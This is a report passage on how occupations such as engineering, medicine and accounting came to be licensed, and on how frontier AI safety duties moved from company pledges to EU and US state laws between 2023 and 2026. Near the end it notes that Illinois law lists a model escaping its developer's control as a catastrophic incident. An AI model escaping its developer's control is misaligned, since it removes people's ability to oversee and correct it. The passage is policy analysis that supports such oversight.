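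Britain shows that a wealthy industrial country can do without a general licence for engineers. According to the Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK*, there is generally no restriction on practising engineering. The law protects four titles, including Chartered Engineer, but registration is voluntary. Statutes, regulations and industry standards reserve only certain jobs for approved people, generally where safety is at stake. These jobs include designing and inspecting reservoirs, fitting gas appliances, maintaining aircraft and, under the Building Safety Act 2022, some work on higher-risk buildings.

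The Engineering Council, which regulates the profession, does not want a general licence. In its *FAQs*, it calls any attempt to control the word "engineer" by law "totally impractical". It also argues that restricting who may practise could stifle innovation and would probably look anti-competitive, although it would support more specialist registers where there is a good case for them. Its position counts against the idea that professions always seek a monopoly.

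Britain and the United States differ less in practice than on paper. American states require a licence to practise engineering, but their exemptions are so wide that, on one estimate, only 31% of civil engineers held one in 2012. Both countries let most engineers work without a personal licence but require approved people for some dangerous work. Britain sets this requirement for particular kinds of work, while American states mainly require a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the design.

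Britain may soon license another profession, fire engineers. A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry recommended that the law recognise and protect the profession, with an independent body to set standards and regulate conduct, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Building Regulations*. The UK government has said it will regulate both the title and the work, which will take an act of Parliament, and it planned to consult on the details in 2026. In July 2026, nine years after the fire, *A single construction regulator* (Wilkinson, 2026) still described the wider reform as something the government intended to do.

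### What predicted an early law

Law and Kim tried to explain why some states regulated an occupation sooner than others. Their data run from 1880 to 1930 and cover eleven occupations, not including accountants: architects, attorneys, barbers, beauticians, dentists, engineers, nurses, physicians, plumbers, teachers and veterinarians.

They used a discrete-time hazard model, which estimates the hazard rate over separate steps of time, in this case the ten years between censuses. Each state stays in the data until it passes a law for the occupation and then drops out. The equation is:

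log[Prₜ / (1 − Prₜ)] = λ + θUᵢₜ + π(Lᵢₜ/Pᵢₜ) + ρ(Lᵢₜ/Pᵢₜ)² + εᵢₜ

- **Prₜ** is the probability that a state without a law adopts one by year t. The whole left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption.
- **Uᵢₜ** is the share of state i's population that lives in urban areas in year t. Law and Kim use it to stand for how often people buy services from strangers whose reputation they don't know.
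- **Lᵢₜ/Pᵢₜ** is the number of people in the occupation, L, divided by the state's population, P. It stands for the political weight of the practitioners.
- **(Lᵢₜ/Pᵢₜ)²** is the same quantity squared. It allows the effect of size to fade or reverse in very large occupations, where members may find it hard to organise or leave the lobbying to others.
- **λ** is a constant, and **θ**, **π** and **ρ** measure how strongly each factor affects the odds.
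- **εᵢₜ** is the error term, which covers everything the model leaves out.

When Law and Kim pooled the eleven occupations, they gave each its own baseline and estimated θ at 1.52, π at 1.32 and ρ at −0.08, with practitioners counted per thousand people. These estimates imply that a state where 70% of people lived in urban areas had about twice the odds of adopting a law as one where 20% did, and that going from one practitioner per thousand people to two nearly tripled the odds. Above about eight per thousand, additional practitioners would lower the odds.

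Physicians had nearly four times the odds of barbers, other things being equal, while engineers had about the same odds as barbers. The result for engineers fits the slow spread of engineering laws.

The results for individual occupations are less consistent. Urbanisation had a statistically significant effect for architects, attorneys, physicians and veterinarians, but not for the other seven. The effect of the number of engineers in a state was significant only until Law and Kim allowed the baseline chance of adoption to change over time. The model therefore explains medicine much better than engineering.

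Carollo and colleagues had far more data. Their database records when states and the federal government regulated more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020, and it distinguishes licences from certification and registration.

Between 1870 and 1940, a state that had not yet regulated an occupation had on average a 1.92% chance of doing so each year. If that chance had stayed constant, half the states would have acted after about 36 years. In practice, rules that began in the early twentieth century took about 35 years on average to reach 25 states, even among occupations that at least half the states eventually regulated. Engineering was faster, taking no more than 23 years. After 1950 the average wait fell by about half.

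Four things stand out as having shortened the wait, or at least as having come before the faster laws:

- **Neighbouring states.** If all of a state's neighbours regulated an occupation, its annual chance of doing so rose by 2.76 percentage points, more than double the average. A legislature could copy a law that had already worked next door. It might also have had to deal with practitioners whom stricter neighbours had driven out, as Oregon's physicians complained in the 1880s.
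- **An existing weaker rule.** Before 1940, a state that already registered an occupation was about two percentage points more likely each year to license it. States later replaced more than half of their certification and registration policies with licences.
- **A larger occupation.** Doubling the number of practitioners raised the annual chance of regulation by about a third before 1940, by the study's estimate. A new board costs money to set up, and a larger occupation can spread the cost over more fees.
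- **A state association.** Within five years of practitioners founding one, the probability that the state regulated the occupation rose by about 20 percentage points.

The association finding rests on 411 state associations in nine occupations, including all four professions in the table. Carollo and colleagues compared states where practitioners had organised with states where they had not yet, adjusting for differences such as the size of the occupation and which party controlled the government. The probability of regulation was not already rising faster in the years just before an association appeared, which makes it more likely that the association made the difference. In nursing, for example, the Maryland nurses' association reported in 1906 that 12 of 21 state societies had already won registration laws and that the rest meant to keep trying.

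One reason to be careful with this result is that practitioners sometimes formed an association because they already planned to seek a law. Florida's engineers did this in December 1916 and had their law by the following May. In such cases the association is partly a sign that a campaign is under way, so founding an association without a campaign might achieve much less.

The other is that the 20 points are an average. The effect was largest for accountants, nurses and pharmacists, and there was none for civil engineers, whose national society had opposed licensing. The study names six occupations with a clear increase, but not physicians or lawyers. Of the four professions in the table, only accounting clearly fits the pattern.

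National associations had no detectable direct effect on when states acted. This fits the history of the AMA, which spent decades asking for licensing laws while the real bargaining took place in state capitals.

The two studies reached different results on cities. Carollo and colleagues found that urban states regulated earlier overall, but that urbanisation slightly reduced the chance of regulation before 1940 once they accounted for the number of practitioners and other state characteristics. Law and Kim also accounted for the size of the occupation, but measured it relative to the population. Large cities might have mattered mainly because they had enough practitioners to pay for a board and lobby for a law. This weakens Law and Kim's argument that urban customers needed protection from strangers, but doesn't rule it out.

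### Public protection or monopoly

The two standard explanations for licensing laws are public protection, in which the state stops bad practitioners from undercutting good ones, and monopoly, in which practitioners use the state to keep out competitors and raise their prices.

Much of the evidence cited for one explanation fits the other equally well. Law and Kim point out that both predict fewer entrants, higher pay and practitioners who lobby for the law. The explanations differ on the quality of service, which should improve if licensing protects the public, but stay the same or get worse if it only creates a monopoly.

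Quality is hard to measure, but death records give some evidence of it for physicians. Law and Kim scored each state from 0 to 7 by how many of seven medical licensing requirements it had, such as a state board, an examination or a four-year degree. They compared the scores with death rates between 1900 and 1930. Each extra requirement was associated with about eight fewer infant deaths per 1,000 children under one, one fewer maternal death per 1,000 births, and two fewer deaths from appendicitis per 100,000 people. The requirements had no significant effect on deaths from cancer, which physicians could do little about.

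This pattern is what one would expect if stricter rules produced better physicians. Appendicitis is especially useful evidence because it strikes more or less at random and surgery could cure it. However, the regressions list no control for the calendar year. Medicine and public health were improving across the country while states were adding requirements, so some of the gains attributed to licensing may have happened anyway. The diabetes result is also puzzling, because insulin gave physicians an effective treatment from 1922, yet states with stricter rules had no significant advantage.

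Law and Kim tested each requirement separately and found that requiring two years of college before medical school and a four-year medical degree reduced the number of physicians. The first licensing law, the state board and the examination had no significant effect. Longer training could plausibly improve care, which fits the public-protection account, but it would also suit a profession that wanted fewer competitors.

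Law and Kim found no sign that stricter rules raised physicians' incomes. This challenges a 1945 study by the economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, who found that physicians earned more than dentists and attributed the difference to licensing. But Law and Kim's income data cover only 1929 to 1932, when every state already had a licensing law and the laws differed only in their requirements for internships, college preparation and a test in basic science. The comparison can show that these additional requirements did not raise incomes much, but not what incomes would have been without licensing.

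Monopoly is a weaker explanation for the pattern in malpractice suits. Each extra requirement was associated with about one more appeal-court case per million people per decade, and physicians strongly opposed such suits. Law and Kim found no evidence that states had tightened their rules in response to lawsuits. Physicians may not have foreseen the increase in suits when they lobbied for the laws.

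Court rulings provide a different kind of test. State courts of the period were suspicious of laws that took from one group to benefit another. Kanazawa, in *The Efficiency of Occupational Licensing during the Gilded and Progressive Eras*, found that these courts were significantly more likely to uphold licensing where customers had trouble judging quality. This suggests that they filtered out some of the least justified laws, but it is weaker evidence of what the people who lobbied for the laws wanted.

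Carollo and colleagues found that states regulated riskier work earlier. They scored occupations on how serious a worker's mistakes could be and how freely and often the worker made decisions, as well as on the complexity of the work and the amount of contact with the public. People in licensed jobs might exaggerate how risky their work is, so the researchers predicted the scores from written descriptions of tasks, including some from 1939. Among occupations of a similar age in the same state and year, a one-standard-deviation increase in any of the three scores raised the relative probability of regulation by five to eight percentage points.

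That evidence for the public-protection explanation isn't decisive, though it looks strong. According to the study's own theory, a law that makes customers trust an occupation increases demand for it, so practitioners gain from useful rules as well as from fewer competitors. Selfish practitioners would therefore have the best chance of getting a law in the occupations where the public also benefits.

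The best evidence for the monopoly account comes from immigration. Carollo and colleagues used where earlier immigrants had settled and what work they did elsewhere to predict how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state. Among occupations of the same size, those that faced more competition from immigrants were more likely to become regulated before 1940. The effect of ordinary inflows was modest, since one extra immigrant for every native-born worker over five years raised the probability by about 11%. Some laws explicitly excluded foreigners. Wisconsin's 1913 CPA act required American citizenship, which protected local accountants from British competitors.

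States have also gone on to license work with little obvious danger. Every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, whose work scores below average on both risk and complexity. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Carollo and colleagues add that barbers needed up to three years of training for a licence around 1900, and that most states had cut this dramatically by the 1930s. That so many states cut the requirement suggests three years of training wasn't necessary for safety.

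Public protection seems to explain fairly well which occupations states regulated first, and monopoly explains more about the details of the laws. Citizenship rules and exemptions for people already in practice did little for customers, but they gave incumbents a reason to support a bill. Medicine and accounting both used such exemptions to win over existing practitioners, which weakened the laws but could help them pass sooner.

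### Triggers and preparation

The rules below followed soon after a disaster or scandal, but in every case someone had proposed or begun to build something similar well before. The common view that professions reform only after a disaster overlooks this earlier work.

| Trigger | Rule that followed | Wait after the trigger | Earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Francis Dam, 1928 | California registers civil engineers | Under 2 years | 3 years, since a bill passed but went unsigned |
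| St. Francis Dam, 1928 | California controls most large dams | 17 months | 11 years, since the first state review of dams |
| New London school, 1937 | Texas licenses engineers | 71 days | 10 months, since engineers formed a state society |
| McKesson & Robbins, 1938 | Auditors must check inventories | Under 18 months | About 24 years, since bankers asked for it |
| Tuskegee exposure, 1972 | Research boards and consent rules | Just under 2 years | 25 years, since the Nuremberg Code |
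| Watergate testimony, 1973 | Law schools must teach ethics | About 1 year | At least 10 years, since most schools began requiring it |
| Enron, 2001 | Congress creates an audit regulator | 240 days | About 25 years, since a similar proposal in Congress |

The wait after the trigger never exceeded two years, but the preparation before it took from ten months to about 25 years. A forecast based only on that wait would leave out most of the reform's duration.

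The preparation column probably overstates how much work was necessary, because with hindsight we can nearly always find someone who had the idea earlier. The Nuremberg judges, for example, were not campaigning for an American statute, and drafting one did not require 25 years. The column is more convincing where there was a bill or an organised campaign, as in California and Texas.

The table also includes only triggers that worked, which is the same bias that affects the four professions. The bridge and dam failures of the late nineteenth century killed many people but led to no registration laws. Leading engineers opposed regulation at the time. After the Penn Central and Equity Funding scandals of the 1970s, accountants avoided a federal audit regulator by using peer review, and binding oversight took another quarter of a century. Britain's fire engineers are a more recent example of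 a slow response to a disaster.

Many rules became binding without a triggering event, including those by which Illinois licensed physicians, New York protected the CPA title, Wyoming registered engineers, and Minnesota's supreme court adopted the 1969 code for lawyers.

The evidence suggests that a trigger can bring forward a rule people have already prepared, and sometimes strengthen it, as WorldCom's collapse did for the audit bill that had lacked votes a month earlier. A trigger much less reliably produces a rule from nothing.

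Neither Law and Kim nor Carollo and colleagues included disasters in their models, so their results can't show how much a disaster raises the annual chance of a new law. Disasters probably had little effect on engineering licensing across the country, since Luna could link only two of the 48 state laws to a disaster.

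## Licensing individual engineers or placing duties on companies

Most people who build frontier AI models work for the company that sells the models, just as most engineers who design cars and aircraft work for the manufacturer. Every American state licenses engineers, but engineers employed by manufacturers usually don't need a licence. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Report of the Future of Professional Engineering Task Force* (2018) estimates that only 15 to 20% of engineering graduates ever get one. If lawmakers copied engineering law for AI, almost no one at a frontier developer would need a licence.

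### The industrial exemption

*The Texas Engineering Practice Act* reserves engineering for licence holders, but it exempts a company's staff when they research, design or make the company's products. The exemption does not cover anyone who offers engineering services to the public.

A Texas manufacturer's own employee can design a new valve for its pumps without a licence. If the manufacturer hires a consulting firm instead, a licensed engineer has to do or supervise the work and seal the final version. The rule depends on who employs the engineer, not on how dangerous the valve is. Some consultants in South Texas apparently believed that working for an exempt client exempted them too, and the Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *EAOR #34, Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption* (2014) corrected them.

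Most states have similar exemptions. *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) found that 38 states exempt manufacturing engineers, 36 exempt aircraft manufacturers under federal aviation authority, and 32 exempt people who work for private utilities. Arkansas has three exemptions in total, while Virginia has 26.

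Companies began campaigning for these exemptions, rather than for repeal, around 1940, when most states already had licensing laws. Bracken, a former chair of Florida's engineering board, summarises a history by Paul Spinden and says the companies argued that licensing was unnecessary to protect the public as long as the employer took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence. *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017) mentions another account, in which the exemption was a concession to get industry to accept the original laws. The two accounts could both be true, but of different states.

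The exemption has been hard to remove. Industry blocked attempts to cut it back in Louisiana in 1993 and in Texas in 2003, according to the NSPE task force. In 2013 South Carolina added an exemption for aircraft engineering. NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* (2013) counts this as a partial success for licensed engineers, because an earlier version of the bill would have exempted every manufacturer.

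### When the employer is not the one who gets hurt

The *American Machinist* argued that engineers' employers could judge their work. A car company usually can judge its engineers' work, unlike a patient choosing a physician. But the company can judge a design correctly and still accept a risk to other people.

The Ford Pinto is the standard example. Stuart Walesh, a licensed engineer and critic of the licensing exemption, writes in *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design, 2022) that Ford's engineers learned they could remove the risk of an exploding fuel tank for $11 a car. By his account, they and their managers decided that settling accident claims would cost less. Greater technical knowledge among the engineers would not have changed that decision.

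The companies' argument from 1940 is better, because liability gives an employer a reason to care about strangers. ASME's *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement by one section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defends the exemption on similar grounds. It supports exempting only companies with proper insurance and adequate safeguards, and argues that these companies have enough at stake to protect the public.

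Liability works only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. A company worth $10 billion might sell a product that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, even though that would prevent $10 billion of expected damage. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy. Liability is therefore reasonable protection against something like a faulty valve, but it protects poorly against the worst accidents that people fear from AI.

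Victims also have to win in court. Sharma (2023) notes in *Setting a Higher Bar* that liability waivers and Section 230 often lead courts to dismiss suits against technology companies before plaintiffs can obtain internal documents. Section 230 is a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others post.

A gas disaster led Massachusetts to remove gas work from its licensing exemption for engineers. In September 2018, explosions and fires in the Merrimack Valley killed one person, injured at least 28 and damaged more than 130 structures, according to FBPE's *NCEES Issues Statement on NTSB Gas Explosion Report*. The gas company's field engineer had no licence, and neither state law nor company policy required a licensed engineer to develop or review the plans, according to the same statement. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, urged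 other states to end their exemptions for gas work too. At the time, 31 states exempted the industry, according to CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*.

A licence might not have been enough, since the investigators also faulted the company for not having all its departments review the plans. Walesh blames the exemption for many other disasters, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, but he concedes that nobody has yet produced data showing that exemptions cause deaths. The old argument for the exemption fails when a product endangers outsiders, but that doesn't mean licensing the engineers would make the product safer.

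### The attempt to license software engineers

In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The state's licensing board asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define what an exam should cover. The societies had been working together since 1993 to develop software engineering as a profession, but they disagreed over the request.

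The ACM's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was "premature" and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. In June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, gives two main reasons for opposing licensing. Software engineers would have to sit the general engineering examination, which covered subjects they did not need, such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Licensing them would also assure the public that they could produce consistently reliable software, when nobody knew enough to promise that.

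An ACM task force looked at licensing for engineers who write software that could kill people, such as the code in aircraft and medical implants. Its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM) that virtually all of these engineers would be exempt from licensing because they worked for companies or the government. They also doubted that a multiple-choice test could measure the relevant skill, or that a test revised every three years could keep up with computing. The task force recommended looking at other approaches, including government regulation, pressure from insurers and independent inspection of the software itself.

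Four years after Texas began licensing software engineers, two Rice University professors concluded in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They wrote that no student had asked them about it. They had opposed licensing from the start, but the finding also relieved them because they had feared licensing would damage computer science courses.

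Texas stopped granting licences on experience alone in 2006, so software engineers had to take an examination in another branch of engineering. Supporters of licensing, including NSPE, the Texas board and the IEEE Computer Society, then persuaded NCEES to develop a national software examination. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) reports that the examination's designers surveyed software professionals and received 323 completed replies from 4,386 working addresses. The specification called for 80 questions, 12 of them on safety, security and privacy. Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require licences for some software engineers once the examination existed, and the rest to follow eventually.

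The examination opened in April 2013, and 81 people took it in its first five annual sittings. NCEES reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. Software engineering had 15 in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES decided in February 2018 to drop the examination and gave it for the last time in April 2019.

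Tim Miller, who ran the examinations for NCEES, gave two reasons why few people took the software engineering examination. Few software graduates were taking the general examination that came first, and state boards were not regulating software engineering, so people had little reason to take it. Collins, an engineering dean who supports licensing, says many competent software engineers were unprepared for the general examination. The industrial exemption can't be the whole explanation, because it also covers most chemical engineers, and hundreds of them still took their examination. But chemical engineers had studied the general subjects and belonged to an established branch of the licensed profession.

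Opposition from the ACM, the best-known society in the field, probably mattered too. In other occupations, having a state association made regulation much more likely.

Texas law now counts computer software among the manufactured products that a company's staff can design without an engineering licence. The same section lets the state's engineering board require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain manufactured products if necessary for public safety. On its face, this would allow the board to require a seal on some software without a new statute.

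### Sharma's proposal for AI engineers

Six years after the last software examination, Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that the law should require a licence to build commercial AI products. She blames harmful AI on engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. One of her examples is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to help hospitals with covid. Some were built within four weeks, and reviewers later found basic errors in how the tools had been trained and tested.

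Under her scheme, engineers would study at accredited universities and get a licence from a body of AI engineers, which could also require an exam or work experience. The profession would write mandatory codes of conduct and technical guidelines, and update them as the technology changed. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for privacy violations. A professional board could then fine the engineer, put them on probation or revoke their licence.

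People harmed by bad engineering could also sue for malpractice. The court would compare the engineer's work with the profession's customary practice, so a bad outcome would not by itself prove negligence. That standard seems fair to engineers who work with unpredictable systems, but it would protect all of them if the whole profession were careless. The same reasoning spared Price Waterhouse after the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

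Sharma also thinks a licence would strengthen engineers against their employers. A manager who wants to release a model before its safety tests are finished can overrule an unlicensed engineer who objects. A licensed engineer could reply that approving the release would put her livelihood at risk and expose the company to a lawsuit. Any licensed replacement would face the same risk. She could also take her licence to another company or use it to attract investors to her own. Sharma expects employers, like hospitals, to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them another reason not to order risky work.

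This argument works only if the law requires a licensed engineer's approval, because otherwise a manager can give the task to someone else. Even with such a law, the engineer might give in, as Peat Marwick's auditors did to clients that showed signs of deceiving investors. An engineer who has one employer and owns many of its shares may find it even harder to refuse than an auditor would, although AI engineers are in such demand that many could leave.

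The proposal also leaves the licensing body to decide who counts as building AI. Sharma sees this as flexibility, but it could equally lead to years of argument. Knight and Leveson had already asked whether a software licence should cover testers, project managers and the people who write a system's requirements, and found no good answer. Her licence would also depend on winning the fight over states' industrial exemptions, which engineers lost in Texas and Louisiana, unless a federal law overrode those exemptions.

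### Mittelstadt's objection

Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that courts should apply a professional standard of care to AI engineers, because the field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature.

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, had made a broader version of the objection in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Companies and governments were publishing ethical principles for AI that resembled those of medicine. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine partly because physicians share the aim of promoting their patients' health, have a long professional history to draw on, know proven methods for turning principles into practice, and answer to boards and courts. He argued that AI development lacked all four conditions. He was criticizing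 reliance on principles, and he suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

His point about common aims still holds. AI engineers work for companies with commercial goals, and the people a model harms may never have used it. But a law can create a duty where no shared aim exists, as Congress did when it made auditors responsible to investors.

The lack of a professional history is a weaker objection, because engineering and accounting both got their first state laws before they had a national code.

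The lack of proven methods is the most serious of his points today. Developers now routinely test models for dangerous abilities and pay people to attack them before release, so a standard could require these practices. But no method reliably shows that a model will behave safely in use. In medicine, a lack of proven treatments helped to end the early licences, but it did not stop states from bringing licensing back in the 1870s.

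Accountability has changed most since 2019, because some AI safety rules are now laws that apply to companies. No board can yet stop an individual from building AI, so Mittelstadt's point is still true of engineers, though it is out of date for their employers.

### When AI writes the code

Sharma's proposal assumes that people do most of the work of building AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. A licence required only of people who write code would not cover most of the company's code.

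Engineering law offers a partial answer, because a licensed engineer can already take responsibility for the work of unlicensed subordinates. A legislature could require a licensed person to approve code regardless of who or what wrote it. But the same filing put each engineer's daily code contribution at over 45 times the 2024 level, and nobody can read that much more code with the same care. Reviewers will presumably use AI for much of the checking. The engineer's signature would then mean that the checking process was sound, which is useful but much weaker than personally verifying a bridge design.

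Training and examinations would also date quickly. Knight and Leveson thought a three-year cycle too slow in 2002, when people still wrote the programs.

Writing code is only part of what makes a model safe or dangerous. Much also depends on what the company trains the model to do, how long it spends on testing and when it releases the model. Senior managers usually make those decisions, and many of them would not need an engineer's licence.

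### Duties on the company or a named officer

A duty on the company applies to those decisions directly. California's dam law of 1929 and the federal audit requirement both worked much this way. For AI, a duty on the company also avoids having to define an AI engineer, and there are far fewer frontier AI companies than people who work for them.

The weakness of placing duties on companies is that a company may treat the penalty as a cost of doing business, much as Ford's managers reportedly treated accident claims. One remedy is to make a named officer personally responsible for compliance. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports, and made it a crime to certify a report they knew to be false. An AI law could similarly require a senior officer to certify, before each release, that the company had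 completed its safety tests and disclosed the results to the regulator.

| Who has the duty | What the duty controls best | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI engineer, through a licence | Incompetent or dishonest work by individuals | Exemptions, AI-written code, pressure from the employer |
| The company | Budgets, testing and release decisions | Penalties that cost less than compliance |
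| A named officer | Decisions that the officer has the power to stop | An officer who lacks information or takes the blame for others |

Regulators can also require a licensed person for one dangerous task without licensing a whole workforce. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* blowout and a six-year process, a federal agency required a licensed engineer to approve certain repairs to the casing and cement of offshore wells, according to Golden. The NSPE task force suggests a broader combination, in which a licensed engineer supervises design decisions while the employer stays financially responsible for its orders.

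For frontier AI, a duty on the company, with a named officer accountable for it, looks more promising than a general licence for engineers. Legislators could write it without first creating a profession, and it would still apply if AI wrote all the code. It would do less than a licence for a junior engineer who sees a problem and can't get anyone to listen. A law could help her more directly by forbidding the company to punish employees who report safety problems or refuse to break safety rules, and she would not need a licence to be protected.

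## AI safety norms from company pledges to law, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers have started to put duties on frontier developers, not on the engineers who work for them. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that turn an existing norm into a duty by requiring these developers to assess, manage and report on the severe risks of their models. A severe risk is something like a model helping a novice build a biological weapon, or carrying out a major cyberattack without a person directing it.

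Companies first promised the US government something close to this on July 21, 2023. The table shows the number of full months from that date until each later pledge or duty took effect.

| Text | What developers promised or must do | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force | Months since first pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Test models before release, publish their abilities and limits | None | None | July 21, 2023 | 0 |
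| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework with limits on severe risk | None | None | May 21, 2024 | 10 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 | 24; 36 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | 29 |
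| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 | 41 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Much the same, plus a yearly external audit | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | 41; 53 |

California therefore had a duty backed by penalties 29 months after the first pledge, and Europe had one after 36 months. These intervals end when an authority gained the power to punish, not when it first used that power, so they can't be compared directly with the 15 to 85 years that the four professions took to get from a national code to strong enforcement.

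### Two rounds of pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises. They told the Biden White House that they would have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, share information about risks, and publish what each model could and couldn't do. They meant the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. No authority could punish a company directly for breaking them. A regulator might have treated a broken promise as a deceptive business practice, but whether that would have worked was uncertain.

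At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia went further by promising to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. Several companies missed the Paris deadline and suffered no legal consequence.

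The Seoul pledge's promise to hold a model back is stricter than anything in the three American statutes that followed. Those laws adopted the pledge's commitment to write and publish a framework, and they let companies set the thresholds.

### The European Union's duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

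On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. A voluntary code backed by binding law is therefore much harder to ignore than the American Medical Association's code of 1847.

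Signatories to the code also agree to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and to check a model against that level before going ahead. This is the closest any binding regime has come to the Seoul promise. But models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Counting from the first pledge understates how long European lawmaking took. The EU's duties began 24 months after that pledge, but 51 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after the proposal.

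### California's law and the two states that copied it

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 that would have required yearly external audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. He signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 follows the approach that the experts called "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for evidence leaves the public exposed. On this reading, SB 53 tries to solve that problem by letting companies design their own safety practices but making them disclose the evidence, partly so that later laws can be better informed.

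New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the change a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect" because it brought New York into line with California. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also stresses that New York chose to harmonise with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork.

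The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes some remaining differences between the New York and California laws. The clearest is the deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act closely follows the other two laws but adds the first American requirement for an external audit of a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The Daily Herald reports that the state's House passed it unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

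The third state's law came nine months after the first, while the CPA title took four years to reach its third state, from 1896 to 1900. The later states saved some work by copying, and the companies had their own reasons to prefer one set of rules to several. But New York had to give up its toughest provisions to match California, so the norm spread quickly in its weaker form.

More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three existing laws may become a national standard in practice, since many developers will probably follow the strictest common rules wherever they operate. If so, the number of states with such laws matters less than it did in medicine or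 engineering, where practitioners could move to a state without one.

### What a developer can be punished for

The state laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the three state statutes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and finds the same definition in California and New York.

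Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test for it, reduce it, and protect unreleased models from theft.

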